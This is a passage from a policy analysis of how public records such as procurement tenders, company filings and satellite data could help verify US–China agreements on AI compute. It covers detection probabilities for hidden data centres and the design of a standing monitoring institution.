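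Undeclared data centres are easier to find, at least when they are large. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100s, which use around 10 megawatts. A building for that many chips may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs the cooling towers of a much larger building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

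Documents can reveal sites below that size. Analysts know about the plans for 3,072 chips in Gansu and 384 in Binhai because the developers published documents, and satellites might not have distinguished either site from an ordinary building. Revealing such sites is the most useful thing tenders could add to satellite monitoring, but it depends on the developer wanting bidders or investors.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It could trace another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, and Chinese filings and tenders could help identify the owners of some of those. Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI has found sites holding only 15% of the world total, although it looked only for the largest sites.

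Limits on military uses would be much harder to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. This is partly because arms inspectors traditionally rely on physical measurements, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent. An inspector can count missiles, but counting servers would not show whether they are running a translation program or choosing targets.

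The thousands of PLA requests that CSET studied show what the PLA wanted, so a public request for a banned system would be a good reason to ask questions. The request would not prove a breach unless the agreement also banned attempts to buy one. The PLA could move the purchase to its classified procedure as soon as the ban took effect.

Some proposals would also restrict research, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that open-source intelligence might catch people who break such rules openly, for example by publishing their results. The IAEA already reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. However, Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. A team could therefore do such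 work secretly on one server.

### What verification researchers expect from public records

Verification researchers give public records a minor role. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, describes ten methods. Inspections need the suspected state's consent, and chips that report their own location need manufacturers' cooperation. Five of the methods need neither: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

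Reading tenders would belong with those five methods, though it is not on the list. Tenders help analysts follow purchases, as customs and financial data do. Anyone can read tenders, whereas governments and banks control most of the other data. According to the survey, states could evade such methods by using shell companies, older chips or underground buildings.

More recent proposals depend heavily on inspections and special hardware. Harack and colleagues describe devices that would record the data passing between chips in a data centre without revealing its contents. A neutral data centre inspected by both countries would then check whether the computing work followed the rules. They think states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing this way after a few years of serious effort, but not today. Satellites and intelligence would show the "broad shape" of a country's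 investment in computing and power, and would make it riskier to leave a site out of an official declaration. Public records could also show the broad shape of this investment and make such omissions riskier.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, sensors in data centres and interviews with staff. They list open-source information only among the "less robust" supplements, as one way to look for undeclared data centres.

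Other researchers would have inspectors track chips instead of buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, probably too little to reveal a secret site. A developer could also hide the chips in an ordinary data centre, since about 500 worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

In Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to move nearly all their AI chips to data centres that both can audit. The plan depends on tracking chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, tracing those outside the giant data centres through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia.

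Customer records work best for chips that a company sold openly. If a reseller smuggled a chip into China, the manufacturer's records may end with the reseller. Tenders often show the final buyer but not where the supplier got the chips, as in Northwestern Polytechnical University's notice for two H200s. An inspector with both kinds of record could try to connect them, especially if an acceptance document included serial numbers. Public records might therefore be most useful for the small share of chips that official records miss.

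### Five traces of a hidden data centre

In an invented example, a Chinese company builds an undeclared data centre. The project could leave five public traces: a tender for servers, a building contract, an application for a power supply, a company filing and a job advertisement. Analysts have a 30% chance of seeing each one.

If analysts have a 30% chance of seeing each of the five traces, and these chances are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Analysts therefore have about an 83% chance of seeing at least one. But a single trace, such as a job advertisement, would not be enough to accuse anyone, and the chance of seeing two or more is only about 47%.

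The traces are independent only if nobody coordinates them. A government that decided to hide the project could order the buyer, the builder, the power company and the recruiter to publish nothing. The chance of finding any trace would then fall towards zero, and looking for more kinds of trace would not help, because the same order would cover them too.

A secrecy order also makes a search that finds nothing less reassuring. Suppose analysts initially think there is a 20% chance that a hidden site exists, and they never mistake an innocent record for evidence of one.

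| Situation | Chance of seeing each trace | Chance of seeing at least one | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secrecy | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Careless secrecy | 10% | 41% | 13% |
| Strict secrecy | 1% | 5% | 19% |

Finding no sign of a project is good evidence that it does not exist if nobody would have hidden it, but almost no evidence if it would have been kept strictly secret.

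Analysts who have found most of the openly planned data centres in a province from public records may overestimate how many hidden ones they would find. The managers of a secret project have none of the usual reasons to publish, such as a legal duty or a need for bidders and investors. They could buy from trusted suppliers by invitation, or take over an existing data centre instead of building a new one.

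Secrecy is rarely perfect, and even the classified reactor project near Leshan left public contracts. But a reactor takes years to build and needs specialised parts, whereas someone can move a few hundred AI chips by lorry.

### Why the records would still be useful

Public records would give inspectors a baseline to compare with China's declarations. The data company Strider and the think tank SCSP reported that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, according to an account by George Washington University. If China declared only 180 sites under an agreement, inspectors could ask about the others. Many might never have been built, but Chinese officials would have to explain each one, and inspectors could visit the location.

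A baseline is most valuable if researchers collect it before negotiations start. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The forecasters stress that they are very uncertain about this. Tenders from earlier years might show who had bought the diverted chips before anyone had a reason to hide the purchase.

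Inspectors can also use documents to decide where to look. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that governments gave the IAEA satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment. Information from governments also led the IAEA to demand a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. Much of that information came from intelligence services. A public tender would be weaker evidence than a stolen document, but a government could show it to inspectors, and to China, without exposing a spy.

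Such leads are useful only if inspectors can follow them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues saw little chance that China would allow safety inspections of its AI infrastructure, and gave this as a reason to monitor from outside. If they are right, public records would matter more, but the records could not replace inspections, because even a complete set of tenders would not show what the chips were computing.

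Monitors can also use public records to check any government's claims, including the American government's. Hannas and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when exaggerated reports of a Soviet lead encouraged an American build-up. They argue that accurate monitoring of Chinese AI would reduce the risk of a similar mistake. The same methods work on American data centres. Epoch AI maps these from satellite images, building permits and local legal documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Chinese officials could use such a map to check an American declaration.

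### How monitoring could harm an agreement

Citing a tender as evidence of a breach could lead China to close the source, but a treaty could reduce this risk. The 2025 draft borrows a promise from Cold War arms treaties not to interfere with the other side's "national technical means", such as satellites. Because that promise was not written for procurement websites, China could probably block foreign readers without breaking it. Negotiators could add a promise to keep procurement and company records open to the other side, although each government would want exceptions for military purchases.

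One-sided monitoring could also increase distrust. Hannas and colleagues accept that China may see a system for watching its AI research as unfriendly, or even as akin to espionage if a government runs it. They reply that China has systematically collected foreign scientific information from open sources since 1958, mostly about the United States. Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, in *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, put the number of Chinese collectors and analysts at more than 60,000. This is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but it would do little to persuade Chinese negotiators that an American monitoring group was neutral.

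False alarms may be the greatest danger. If analysts examined 250 lawful data centres and wrongly flagged 2% of them, they would make five false accusations. If they also found one real breach, China could point to the five mistakes, and American opponents of the agreement could cite all six flags as proof of cheating. Analysts could raise fewer false alarms by requiring two independent traces before flagging a site, but in the five-trace example that would cut their chance of catching a real breach from 83% to 47%.

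### A standing institution

The most detailed design for permanent monitoring is the prototype "watchboard" that Hannas and colleagues described in 2022 to warn of progress towards general AI in China. They began with a database of organisations and scientists, drawn from conference programmes, the staff of brain-inspired AI institutes and the bylines of Chinese journal articles. They then listed warning signs, risky research areas and search terms in Chinese and English. Software would regularly search the database, academic collections and the internet for these terms and alert an analyst to anything new.

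An early test of this monitoring went fairly well. A 2017 survey had dropped Xiamen University from its list of organisations working on AGI after a project there ended. In 2021 CSET found that the university had a new AI institute with an unusually large number of tenured and tenure-track staff, and that its researchers had written 93 papers with colleagues at Tencent. CSET did not find a major AGI programme but concluded that the university was moving back towards the subject.

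The researchers were slower to notice Wuhan, although the evidence was public. A school at Wuhan University had published more AI papers in Chinese journals than any other organisation in 2015, and the second most in 2020. The researchers had also seen a $10.2 million government grant to a brain-mapping project in the city, but set it aside as an outlier; the average grant in their sample was about $115,000. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre there in May 2021. Analysts should not expect to find a hidden centre easily when they can overlook one that its owners announced.

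Hannas and colleagues wrote that the watchboard would need stable ownership and funding to become fully operational. Chhabra and colleagues propose a permanent American centre for studying foreign science from open sources. It would be independent, like the National Science Foundation, and sit outside the intelligence agencies, which they say have neglected open sources since the end of the Cold War. But they designed it to help the United States compete, including by guiding research spending and detecting unwanted technology transfer, so China would have little reason to trust its findings about an agreement.

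The staff's backgrounds could cause suspicion too. Hannas and Chang (2023) told a US Senate forum, in *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios*, that they had managed the collection of Chinese scientific material for the CIA before joining CSET. That experience makes them unusually well qualified, but Beijing could easily cite it to dismiss their work as espionage.

A body that both governments could use would have to examine both countries. The 2025 draft treaty includes a technical body that would share everything it learned with Washington and Beijing, and that body could include a public-records unit. Another option is an independent institute that publishes its own findings. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post named after anti-money-laundering checks, suggests linking records of ownership, procurement, construction, energy and hiring in one network.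 Its author calls the idea "very raw". Most of the sources it suggests are American or European, so the system would need separate sources for China.

The staff would need people who read Chinese tenders and company accounts fluently, people who know American permits and filings equally well, and specialists in chips, power supplies and satellite images. Software could do the first search, but the Wuhan grant shows why someone has to investigate odd results. 38 North keeps a small permanent staff and uses many outside contributors, which would also suit a subject that needs so many kinds of expertise.

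The archive would have to start before any agreement, and an independent organisation would have to hold a second copy. Inspectors from both countries should be able to read any document the analysts kept private.

The institution should also decide in advance how to handle mistakes. It could require evidence from two independent sources for any public accusation and give the government concerned a fixed time to reply. It should publish corrections as prominently as the original claims, and keep a public count of how many of its warnings proved wrong so that governments can judge how seriously to take later warnings.

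Money from a single government would make the institution look partisan and leave it vulnerable to a change of policy, as 38 North's founders learned when their institute lost its South Korean grant in 2018. Chipmakers and companies that sell Chinese data would also be poor funders, because both profit from particular findings. Several governments and foundations could commit money for about ten years, with no power over what the institution publishes. The South Korean grant was worth less than $2 million a year, so a useful public-records team need not be expensive. A team that covered two countries and bought its own satellite images would cost more.
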